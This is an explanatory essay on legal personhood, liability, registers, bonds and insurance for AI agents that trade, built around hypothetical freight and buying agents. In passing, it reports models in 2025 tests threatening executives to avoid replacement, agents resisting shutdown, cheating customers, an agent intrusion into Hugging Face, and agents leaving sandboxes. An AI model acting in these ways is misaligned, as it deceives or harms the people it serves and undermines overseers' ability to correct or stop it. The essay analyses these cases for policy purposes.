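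The best answer to this problem is that AI systems will probably become more capable whether or not they have rights, and that denying them rights leaves them with less to lose at every stage. There is some evidence that the threat of replacement can already affect a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, some models threatened executives who planned to replace them. But the argument hardly applies to the manufacturer's buying agent, which spends the manufacturer's money for the manufacturer's purposes. The manufacturer can already make contracts and sue. The argument would matter for agents that kept their earnings and spent them on their own goals, which few, if any, do yet.

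### Something to lose

The law professor Wulf Kaal starts from reputation rather than from whether AI agents deserve rights. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), an agent with an earned record has something to lose, and under certain conditions the risk of losing it can discourage misconduct. The incentive weakens if an innocent agent could lose its record through a mistake or a decision by someone who benefits.

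Suppose a freight agent's good record is worth $10,000 in future profit. The agent can make $3,000 by cheating a customer, but has a 50% chance of losing its record if it does. Cheating costs it $5,000 on average, so honesty is more profitable. Now suppose that mistakes and rivals' false complaints destroy 40% of records, whatever the agents do. An honest agent's record is then worth only $6,000 on average. Cheating costs the agent half of that on average, or $3,000, which is the same as the gain. If wrongful destruction were any more common, cheating would be more profitable than honesty.

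Kaal applies similar reasoning to switching agents off. An agent that expects to get back its record, and whatever else it needs to resume, may do better to accept a temporary pause than to resist. This holds only if enough of its goals can wait and it would lose the record if caught resisting. If the pause might be indefinite, the agent has less incentive to accept it and may have an incentive to resist.

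He concludes that it matters who can stop an agent's record from being wrongfully destroyed. This protection is much narrower than the rights Salib and Goldstein propose, and most agents wouldn't need personhood to benefit from it, since an operator could appeal against a false complaint on the agent's behalf. An ownerless agent has nobody to do this, but Kaal's incentive would work on it only if a new record were hard to build.

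### A person to hide behind

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published the standard case against personhood, *Of, For, and By the People*, in 2017. They accept that a legislature could make AI systems legal persons. They mainly worry that people would use these legal persons to avoid their own liabilities, and that anyone harmed by one might have no effective way to get compensation.

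In the case of the broken part, the agent vendor was responsible for $120,000 of the visitor's losses because its product didn't verify certificates. If the buying agent were a legal person with $50,000, the vendor could argue that the agent had been careless and should pay. If a court agreed, the visitor would collect $50,000 and lose the other $70,000. American legislators have the same concern. Maynard told SAN that he wanted to make sure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", and Froomkin also thinks developers might use an AI's personhood to deny responsibility for what they built.

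Creditors have lost money before because a debtor was legally separate from its members. Twenty-two countries and the European Economic Community belonged to the International Tin Council, which tried to keep the price of tin stable. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the members weren't liable for the debts because the council was a legal person in its own right.

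Supporters of personhood can answer that it doesn't have to release anyone from liability. A legislature could let the visitor sue both the agent and the company that deployed it, as with an employee and an employer, and the agent's $50,000 would then add to what the visitor could collect. And anyone who wants a liability shield can already get one by registering an LLC.

This answer works, but personhood then adds little whenever a claimant can find a solvent deployer. If the legislature also gives agents limited liability, owners would divide their business among thinly funded entities, as Zucca found. The shield objection is weakest for ownerless agents, which have no known owner to protect, though a hidden owner would have an extra reason to stay hidden.

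### Punishing something that can be copied

A court could take money from an AI agent's wallet, or order someone to delete or retrain the agent. Whether that punishes the agent depends on what counts as the agent. The freight agent might consist of a language model that thousands of other agents use, plus its own instructions, memory and wallet key. Deleting one running copy achieves little if another exists, and deleting the model would also stop thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong.

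AI agents are also difficult to deter because, unlike humans, they can be copied. An agent that cared only about finishing its task might lose nothing if a court had it deleted, as long as a copy could finish the task.

If legal personhood were attached to an AI agent's software, the agent could escape a fine by copying the software. One way to prevent this is for a statute to define the artificial person as a registered account with a particular key, whatever software uses it. Copying the key wouldn't double the money in the account. Courts could then fine the account, much as they already punish companies, which they can't imprison, by taking their money or their licences. But the fine deters misconduct only if the risk of losing money affects what the software does, and that depends largely on how people trained and instructed it. In most cases the law could fine those people instead.

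Pope Leo XIV raised a broader objection in October 2026, when he told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported. Defenders of personhood can reply that holding an agent responsible doesn't make any human less responsible, just as prosecutors can charge both a company and its directors with the same fraud. But prosecutors have often settled with a company and charged nobody who worked there, which partly supports the Pope. Giving agents more money wouldn't address his concern either, because a well-funded agent could compensate the injured visitor in full without any human having to explain why it had accepted the weak steel.

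### Duties without rights

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should have a legal duty to obey the law without being legal persons, so they couldn't own property or sue anyone. The co-authors worry about "AI henchmen", agents that carry out illegal orders a human employee might refuse.

An agent that broke this duty couldn't pay damages, so it would be mainly up to people to make agents comply. Developers would train their agents to refuse illegal orders, and governments could forbid anyone to deploy agents in sensitive work unless tests showed that the agents refused such orders.

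The duty could also help with attribution. The American anti-hacking statute probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion, partly because no human at OpenAI intended it. If AI agents had a duty not to break into computers, a legislature could make a company liable whenever its agent breached that duty, much as an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. This wouldn't require finding a human with a guilty mind or giving the agent its own money.

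The proposal is difficult to apply because much of the law is vague. A rule against entering other people's computers is fairly clear, though judges can disagree even about that, as *Amazon v. Perplexity* shows. A duty to take reasonable care when buying steel is much less clear. An agent would be a poor buyer if it refused every order with some legal risk, but refusing only flagrant crimes wouldn't have helped the injured visitor. The proposal therefore suits serious, well-defined offences better than ordinary commercial disputes.

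### The Roman slave's fund

Roman businesses relied heavily on people who had almost none of the bundle. Slaves ran shops and even banks, although in law they owned nothing. A master could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for a slave to manage. The master still owned the fund, but a merchant who had dealt with the slave could sue the master for:

- the value of the fund, after deducting anything the slave owed the master
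- any further amount by which the master had gained from the deal
- the whole debt, if the master had authorised the deal or put the slave in charge of that business.

The Romans designed these rules to let masters profit from people they had enslaved. Modern writers borrow only the legal technique. The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo discusses a digital *peculium* for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013).

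If a $50,000 fund backed the $60,000 order, the supplier could collect only $50,000 of the price unless the manufacturer had approved the order or kept the extra parts. Suppliers would take on more of the risk, so they would need to know how much was in the fund. Anyone can see the balance of a blockchain wallet, but not what its agent has already promised to other people. Five suppliers could each accept a $50,000 order after seeing the same $50,000 balance.

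The fund works badly for accidents. When a slave injured someone, a Roman master could pay compensation or hand over the slave. A copy of the buying agent would be worth little to the injured visitor, who also never agreed to a $50,000 limit. A digital *peculium* therefore makes sense for contracts between businesses that know about the limit, as long as the deployer stays fully liable to everyone else.

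### Choosing capacities one at a time

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and co-authors take this piecemeal approach furthest in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle, and they argue that societies can assemble different bundles to solve different practical problems without first deciding whether AI is conscious. For example, courts might need to be able to sanction an agent that makes contracts, but that doesn't require giving the agent every right a human has.

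Applied to the parts order, the five capacities have quite different costs and benefits:

| Capacity | What it could add | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Own property | Settles who owns an ownerless agent's money | Helps the agent build up resources that no person controls |
| Make contracts | Gives the supplier a contract when there is no deployer | Lets a deployer say that the agent made the deal for itself |
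| Sue | Lets the freight agent recover its $4,000 | Could flood courts with claims that cost almost nothing to write |
| Be sued | Gives the manufacturer a defendant | Is worth only what the agent has |
| Be punished | Adds little to being sued | Fails if a copy carries on |

A critic could say that granting agents one legal capacity will lead to others. After the US Supreme Court treated corporations as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment in 1886, their rights kept expanding, according to SAN. An agent that could own property and sue might soon have lawyers arguing that the state can't delete it without a hearing. Ships are a counterexample, since they have been defendants for centuries without gaining further rights. This may be because a ship, unlike a corporation, can't pay lawyers to argue for more rights. That suggests legislators should be much more cautious about letting agents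 own property and sue than about letting people sue agents.

Letting people sue an agent also fits the freight case best. The manufacturer could sue the agent and its wallet, as a fuel supplier sues a ship, and other victims could share in whatever the court seized. But a ship is worth arresting because it is valuable and has to come into port. The freight agent can empty its wallet in seconds, so suing it would be worthwhile only if someone had already put money where the agent couldn't move it.

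## Registration, identification and compulsory funds

The freight business has long used funds that traders can't withdraw. Under American federal law, anyone who arranges freight transport by lorry between states for a fee must register and provide $75,000 in security. They can pay the money into a trust fund or buy a surety bond. With a bond, a bond company promises to pay if the broker breaks its contracts, and then recovers the money from the broker. People who broker freight without registering are personally liable for their customers' losses, even if they work through a company.

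If the 10,000 parts had to cross a state line, the freight agent's owner was probably already breaking this law. The federal register is public, so the manufacturer's agent could have searched it before paying $5,000, but nobody had instructed it to. Several scholars and a US senator now propose registers for AI agents more generally. Their plans differ mainly in who has to check the register and whether registration also requires a fund.

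### A name behind every agent

Employers have to check a worker's identity, and banks have to check that a company exists before they open an account for it. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, wants the same for AI agents that trade:

1. Whoever deploys an agent registers it and gets an ID for it.
2. The register names a person or business that is legally responsible for what the agent does.
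3. Anyone dealing with the agent must verify its ID, and each transaction must disclose the responsible person.
4. If the deal goes wrong, the customer sues that person.

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) presents registers like this as part of the infrastructure a government needs to make and apply rules at all.

A register helps identify an agent's owner but doesn't settle whether the owner is liable for what the agent does. Hadfield and Koh point out that courts rarely hold people liable for things they couldn't foresee or prevent, and that agency law usually limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's authority. The freight agent's registered owner could still raise both points. To prevent this, a legislature would have to make whoever registers an agent liable for everything it does, which is close to strict liability. Hadfield and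 Koh's alternative is to let people sue the agent itself, provided it has assets that a court can seize.

A register also needs a rule for what counts as one agent. Arbel and co-authors note that AI agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several copies of different models working together. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's act to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units of their own. The manufacturer needs only thin identity, because it wants the owner's name regardless of which copy took the money. Thick identity matters for penalizing the agent itself or tracking its record. Hadfield thinks the law can set the boundaries of an agent by decree, as it does for companies when it requires each one to take a unique name and formally dissolve before it disappears.

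Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should blacklist an agent permanently. A permanent record warns future customers, but in some of the economic models they cite, it also leads customers to crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. American credit bureaus remove most unpaid debts from credit reports after seven years, and a register of agents could similarly delete old breaches.

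### What an ID would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and co-authors, 2024) describes an ID that combines an identifier for one running copy of a system with attributes such as how it behaves and which other agents it has created. Whoever designs the scheme has to decide which attributes to include, who may read them and how far anyone can verify them. The freight agent's ID might list its operator, its model version, two earlier complaints and the agent that launched it.

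An agent's ID could link to records of incidents involving any agent built on the same model, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to maintenance records for its engines and other systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID would let somebody stop the agents causing harm and leave the others running.

These IDs don't oblige anyone to pay, and they do little good if an operator can make new ones for free. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft submitted to a body that writes internet standards, would tie each ID to a security chip whose key nobody can copy, so each fake identity would need its own device. If a device costs $30, a thousand fake identities would cost $30,000, which should discourage people from inventing reviewers in bulk. But the freight agent's owner made $4,500 more by cheating one customer than by doing the job, and buying a new $30 device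 would barely reduce that gain. The draft also lets software without a chip register at a lower level of trust.

### Limited liability as a reward

Compulsory registers have to catch people who stay out. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would rather give owners a reason to come in, and proposes three tiers:

- *Basic registration* gives the agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
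- *Standard registration* creates a legal object with defined attributes and gives legal protections to those who register.
- *Full registration* also requires a surety bond, posted through a smart contract, and a Ricardian contract for resolving disputes. A Ricardian contract is one that both people and software can read.

The incentive to register is limited liability, which a court could remove by piercing the veil. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to price policies, which would attract more owners without a government mandate.

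Owners have little reason to register for limited liability alone, because they can already form an LLC for $70 without posting a bond. Registration would have to offer something more, such as access to customers who refuse to deal with unbonded agents. It could also leave victims worse off. If full registration capped the freight agent's liability at a $75,000 bond, a pedestrian with $800,000 of injuries would be better off suing an unregistered owner who could pay. Owners could also split a business among many registered agents, as Zucca found with companies, unless the register counted everything under common control together.

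### A check before every act

Blycha and colleagues published the most elaborate design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in November 2026. AULA is meant to establish an agent's authority before it acts, so that nobody has to reconstruct it in court. It works roughly like this:

1. A company registers its agent, and the register links the entry to an identified legal person.
2. The company sets out the agent's authority in a legal document that has a machine-readable version.
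3. Before each governed act, separate software called a legal interlock compares the act with that document and with any other contract or law that applies.
4. The agent presents a credential to the other company, whose software checks it against the register.
5. If the agent creates a helper, the helper gets its own credential and can't have more authority than its creator. When the company revokes the agent's authority, every credential below it stops working too.

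The interlock would have blocked the 15,000-part order because its $60,000 total exceeds the $50,000 limit. The fifth step also fills a gap in AP2, which has no rule for passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. The interlock applies the idea behind the market access rule for brokers to any company that deploys an agent.

AULA looks much less certain when a legal requirement isn't numerical. A spending limit becomes a simple rule, but for a standard such as loyalty AULA relies on software that interprets meaning, and that software can be wrong. The interlock would have caught the agent's failure to open the steel certificate only if somebody had written a clause requiring the agent to open it. Revocation ends an agent's authority but doesn't undo the contracts the agent has already made.

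AULA is a design, and its effect on how agents behave is untested. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's governance and legislative basis among their open questions. They also keep parts of it confidential and invite governments to commercial talks.

### Collars and capital for ownerless agents

All of this assumes somebody will put their name in the register. Boddy and co-authors, whose abstract appears on Legal Theory Blog, treat agents without such a person separately, borrowing from medieval English law on dogs. Under the Charter of the Forest of 1217, people living near the royal forests had to have three claws cut from a dog's forefoot so it couldn't chase deer, and paid three shillings if an inspector found they hadn't.

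An owned AI agent would carry a "digital collar", an ID that shows what it can do and who is responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable principal would have to incorporate and hold assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and co-authors think ownerless agents might choose to meet these requirements because they need the network to get anything done.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed looser rules in 2026 that would let AI agents own and run companies. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) reports the historian Yuval Noah Harari's objection that nobody can punish an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up. A capital requirement is meant to give agents money to lose. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson and Tyler Cowen say this requirement will restrain an agent only if the agent has a lasting identity,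 values money highly and faces a legal system that can credibly take its money away.

The freight agent would fail the identity condition today, since it can get a new wallet in a moment. A locked deposit would make the legal threat credible, but it couldn't make the agent value money, which depends on how people trained it. The manufacturer could still collect from the deposit even if the agent didn't care about losing it, so the case for compulsory capital doesn't rest on deterrence alone.

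### What is law so far

No country appears to require AI agents to register before they trade. The most detailed official proposal is the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July as the only sponsor, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee.

The June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) covers agents that consumers use on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. A company offering such an agent must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and may be able to do so by vouching for itself. The FTC or an approved certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The agent must keep records, stay within limits that the user can revoke, and get the user's specific consent before passing its authority to another agent. The FTC can strike the company off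 the register or fine it for breaches of these duties, counting each affected user as a separate violation.

Large platforms would have to let registered agents in and could refuse unregistered ones, which gives agent companies a strong reason to register. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds that the bill doesn't determine when an agent binds its user or who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill also doesn't cover agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does. The draft lists no duty to hold capital or insurance, and it lets users order the deletion of records that a seller might need as evidence. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the FTC would develop proposals on harm to businesses from fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes by these agents. The bill wouldn't apply to the parts order anyway,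 unless the supplier had 50 million customers.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to limit what an agent can reach, make particular people accountable for it, and test and monitor it. Companies remain liable for their agents under ordinary law. The framework can help careful deployers, and a court might treat it as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but it does nothing about operators who want to stay hidden.

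According to the American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, fraud used to require human effort, which limited it, but AI agents remove that limit because they can generate identities, documents and trading histories in bulk. The association, a private body that settles disputes outside court, released a Legal Context Protocol for agents in June 2026. The protocol binds only those who adopt it. Agreeing to arbitrate can still be valuable when the two companies are in different countries, since courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce an arbitrator's award, although they can't do so if nobody can find the losing party.

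The tools already available to companies mostly manage their own agents. Blycha and colleagues mention Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which handles agents' identities inside an organisation, and an NVIDIA platform, launched in September 2026, that can quarantine an agent trying to leave its sandbox. An outsider with a claim for damages gets nothing directly from either product.

### Bonds, insurance and the uninsured driver

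Bonds and insurance policies both provide money to cover losses, but they differ in who finally bears the loss. A bond company expects the operator to repay whatever it pays out, so it wants to know who the operator is and whether they have money. This makes it fairly good at checking identity. An insurer expects to bear some losses and spreads them over everyone who pays premiums. Insurance suits accidents, such as the broken part, but insurers generally won't cover an owner's deliberate fraud, so bonds are better suited to broken promises.

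Motor insurance is the closest working model. Since the 1930s, Britain has required drivers to insure against injuring other people. In 1946 the insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. Every motor insurer has to belong and contribute, so insured drivers pay for uninsured ones through their premiums. Police cameras compare number plates with a database of policies, and officers can seize an uninsured car.

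Britain has adapted this system for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 statute, the insurer pays the victim first and then claims the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the insurer of the manufacturer's buying agent would pay the $800,000 to the visitor injured by the broken part, and would then have to argue with the supplier, the vendor and the developer about their shares. The insurer could also refuse to cover any agent that didn't keep proper logs.

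Some scholars favour compulsory insurance without registering agents as companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) proposes strict liability for both the producers and the users of AI agents, perhaps with mandatory insurance, and compares this liability to the old rule for keepers of dangerous animals.

A fund for victims of ownerless agents would need some of the Bureau's limits on claims. A business could invent a theft by an untraceable agent and claim for it, or run the thieving agent itself. The Bureau faces the same risk of fraud with unidentified cars, so it pays for property damage in those cases only if somebody was also significantly hurt. It can also refuse passengers who knew that their driver was uninsured. Under similar rules, the fund would pay a bystander injured by an ownerless agent but not a manufacturer that sent $5,000 to a stranger without checking the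 register. That seems right, since the manufacturer could have protected itself.

### How large a bond the freight agent needs

Suppose the freight agent takes ten jobs a day at $5,000 each, paid in advance, and customers don't find out whether a lorry came until seven days later. At any time, the agent holds $350,000 for 70 unfinished jobs. Its operator would make $35,000 by completing them all, at $500 a job, but could disappear with the full $350,000. Assume the owner deposited the bond in cash under a false name, so victims can recover money only from the bond.

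| Rule | What the owner keeps by disappearing | Does it beat $35,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No bond | $350,000 | Yes |
| $75,000 bond | $275,000 | Yes |
| $350,000 bond that pays proven losses, and 60% of victims claim | $140,000 | Yes |
| $350,000 bond, forfeited in full on proof of fraud | $0 | No |

The $75,000 bond that American freight brokers post would repay these customers only 21 cents on the dollar. The third row shows that a large bond isn't enough by itself. Even a $1 million bond would make no difference, because the owner gets back any share that victims don't claim. Making the owner forfeit the whole bond solves this, and the unclaimed part could go to the fund for victims of ownerless agents.

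Nobody can be sure of proving fraud. If the chance of proving it is 90%, the owner expects to lose $315,000 of a $350,000 bond and keep $35,000, which equals the honest profit. So the minimum bond is about $350,000, ignoring the future business that an honest operator would also keep.

An established operator can afford the bond. At 2% a year it would cost $7,000, and the agent earns $5,000 a day. A newcomer without a credit history would probably have to lock up the whole sum. It could instead start with one job at a time and a $5,000 deposit, or ask for less money in advance. If customers paid half on delivery, the operator would gain only $175,000 by disappearing, and a bond of about $156,000 would deter that.

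The bond therefore has to grow with the amount of work under way. A smart contract could reserve $5,000 of it for each new job and block further jobs once the whole bond was reserved. That would also solve the problem of the digital *peculium*, where five suppliers could all rely on the same balance.

### One faulty model and an empty pool

Covering accidents takes more money than any single agent can provide. For example, a pool of 10,000 freight agents, each with a 1% chance a year of an error that costs an outsider $50,000, would average about 100 claims a year, or $5 million. If the pool charged each agent $650 a year, it would collect $6.5 million, enough for 130 claims. As long as the errors are independent, the year's premiums would cover the claims more than 99% of the time.

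Hadfield and Koh, like Zucca, warn that copied agents may all make the same error. Suppose 4,000 of the agents run on one model, and a bad update causes 30% of them to make the $50,000 error in the same week. The pool then faces 1,200 claims totaling $60 million and can pay less than 11 cents on the dollar.

If an update like that comes once in twenty years, an extra $300 a year per agent would cover its average cost, but after five years the pool would have saved only $15 million. The pool could bill each member for the rest, but operators with little money would close their companies and register new ones.

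The register could help here if it records which model each agent uses, as Chan and co-authors suggest. A pool that capped each model at 10% of its agents would face 300 claims from the same flaw, totaling $15 million. That is a quarter of the original loss but still more than twice the year's premiums.

American nuclear power has a better arrangement for rare, enormous losses. Each reactor's operator buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which makes about $16 billion available. This works because the operators are large, known companies that can't move their reactors elsewhere. In agent commerce, model developers resemble these operators much more than deployers do, and only developers can fix the model. Losses above the insurance limit should therefore be paid mostly by developers.

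The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If the law required insurance for AI agents and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would effectively ban the agents unless the government provided cover.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Identifies a person? | Attributes the act? | Reaches assets? | Changes behaviour? |
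|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of responsible persons (Hadfield and Koh) | Yes, if the entry is true | Only with a new liability rule | Whatever the registrant has | Yes, if the registrant has money |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Only if the ID names one | Supplies evidence | No | Mainly by helping others stop harmful agents |
| Werbach's full registration | Probably, through the bond company | Partly, through its contract for disputes | Up to the bond | Up to the bond |
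| AULA (Blycha and colleagues) | Yes, through what the agent presents | Yes, for recorded authority | Adds no fund | Blocks breaches of clear rules |
| Boddy's collar | Yes | Left mostly to tort law | Whatever the owner has | Yes, if the owner has money |
| Boddy's incorporation | Names a company but no human | To the company | Required capital or insurance | Only if the agent values its money |
| AI AGENT Act | Yes, the provider | Only a pattern of violations | Adds no fund | Through fines and deregistration |
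| Singapore's framework | Inside the company | Left to ordinary law | Adds no fund | Through advice |
| Legal Context Protocol | Can't compel a hidden operator | By agreement | Adds no fund | Among adopters |
| Compulsory insurance and a victims' fund | Needs a register, but the fund can pay without a name | Not before the victim is paid | Up to the policy or fund limit | Depends on premiums and exclusions |

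None of the options in the table does well on all four tests, but several can be combined. A register of responsible persons, a bond for prepaid work and compulsory insurance for injuries would together cover most of what the freight agent and the buying agent could do wrong, provided the agents' operators joined.

### Agents that never register

A thief won't register an agent, and if an agent has no owner, a court has nobody to order to register it. Broughel presses this point in *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* against Pearson and Cowen, who largely concede it in their essay. They propose making everyone the agent needs, such as companies that sell computing power or move money, liable for dealing with an agent that is unregistered or has no capital.

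Registration can work without every company joining. When web browsers began to label sites without a security certificate as "not secure", most sites got one, though no law required it. But certificates spread because they became free and automatic, and fraudulent sites now have them too. A certificate proves who controls a web address but does not show whether they are honest. Registers of agents face the same trade-off, because cheap registration attracts nearly everybody but proves very little.

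Impostors can also get past strict registers. Criminals in the American freight business pose as registered brokers by using stolen or purchased registration numbers. An agent's credential is harder to steal if its key can't leave a chip, but the association of arbitrators' concern about generated documents still applies. Whoever issues the credential needs to check the identity of the person applying for it, and should be liable for checking badly.

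A merchant also has to know that it is dealing with an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that counterparties who serve only agents could insist on IDs, but those who also serve ordinary software would find this harder because ordinary programs don't have IDs. An unregistered agent could pass itself off as a simple script or as a person using a browser.

Even so, the reply seems strong for large sales. The manufacturer has good reason to refuse an unregistered freight agent, and could do so with one line in its buying agent's settings. If 80% of customers had such a rule, the dishonest agent's 70 prepaid jobs would fall to 14, and its takings from $350,000 to $70,000. The reply is weaker when the agent is the customer and pays first, because a host in a country without the rule loses nothing by accepting the money. It fails almost completely for an agent that breaks into a haulage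 firm's booking system, because the agent gets in without showing a registration.

### Privacy, cost and the registrar's power

A public register that linked every agent to its owner would let competitors watch what a manufacturer buys and from whom. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and the people who use them. A register could instead work like number plates, which anyone can read but only the authority can match to an owner. AULA's registry also keeps the owner's name from the public, and confirms only that an identified legal person is responsible for the agent. But a company that deals with the agent learns who that person is from what the agent presents, so the manufacturer would know whom to sue if the freight agent took its money.

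The cost of registration depends on what has to register. An agent may create a thousand helpers for a job that lasts ten minutes, so even a $1 fee for each helper would add an absurd $1,000 to the job. Registering the deployer once and letting it issue credentials to the helpers is much cheaper. Tiny payments are harder to accommodate. A check that costs one cent adds at least 10% to most x402 payments, but exempting small payments would protect an operator that cheats a million buyers out of a few cents each. Basing the exemption on an operator's total sales would be better. Under Warner's draft, by contrast, even a person who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider and has to register.

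Whoever keeps the register can shut a business down by deleting an entry. Broughel's title recalls Operation Choke Point, a programme begun in 2013 in which the US Justice Department investigated banks that served payday lenders and other businesses it considered high-risk. Critics said it cut off lawful companies without giving them a hearing, and the department ended it in 2017. A register that every host and payment company had to consult would be a far more effective way to cut companies off. Anyone who stole control of it could also register false owners or revoke a rival's agents.

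The IETF draft divides power among an authority that sets policy, operators that keep the databases and registrars that deal with applicants, much like the system for internet domain names. Warner's draft forbids certification bodies that depend on a single agent company or platform for most of their revenue. It also requires a platform that excludes an agent on security grounds to publish its reasons and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem, with an appeal to the FTC. But the platform can keep the agent out during those 14 days, and a company that relies on its agents to buy parts might have to stop production before they end.
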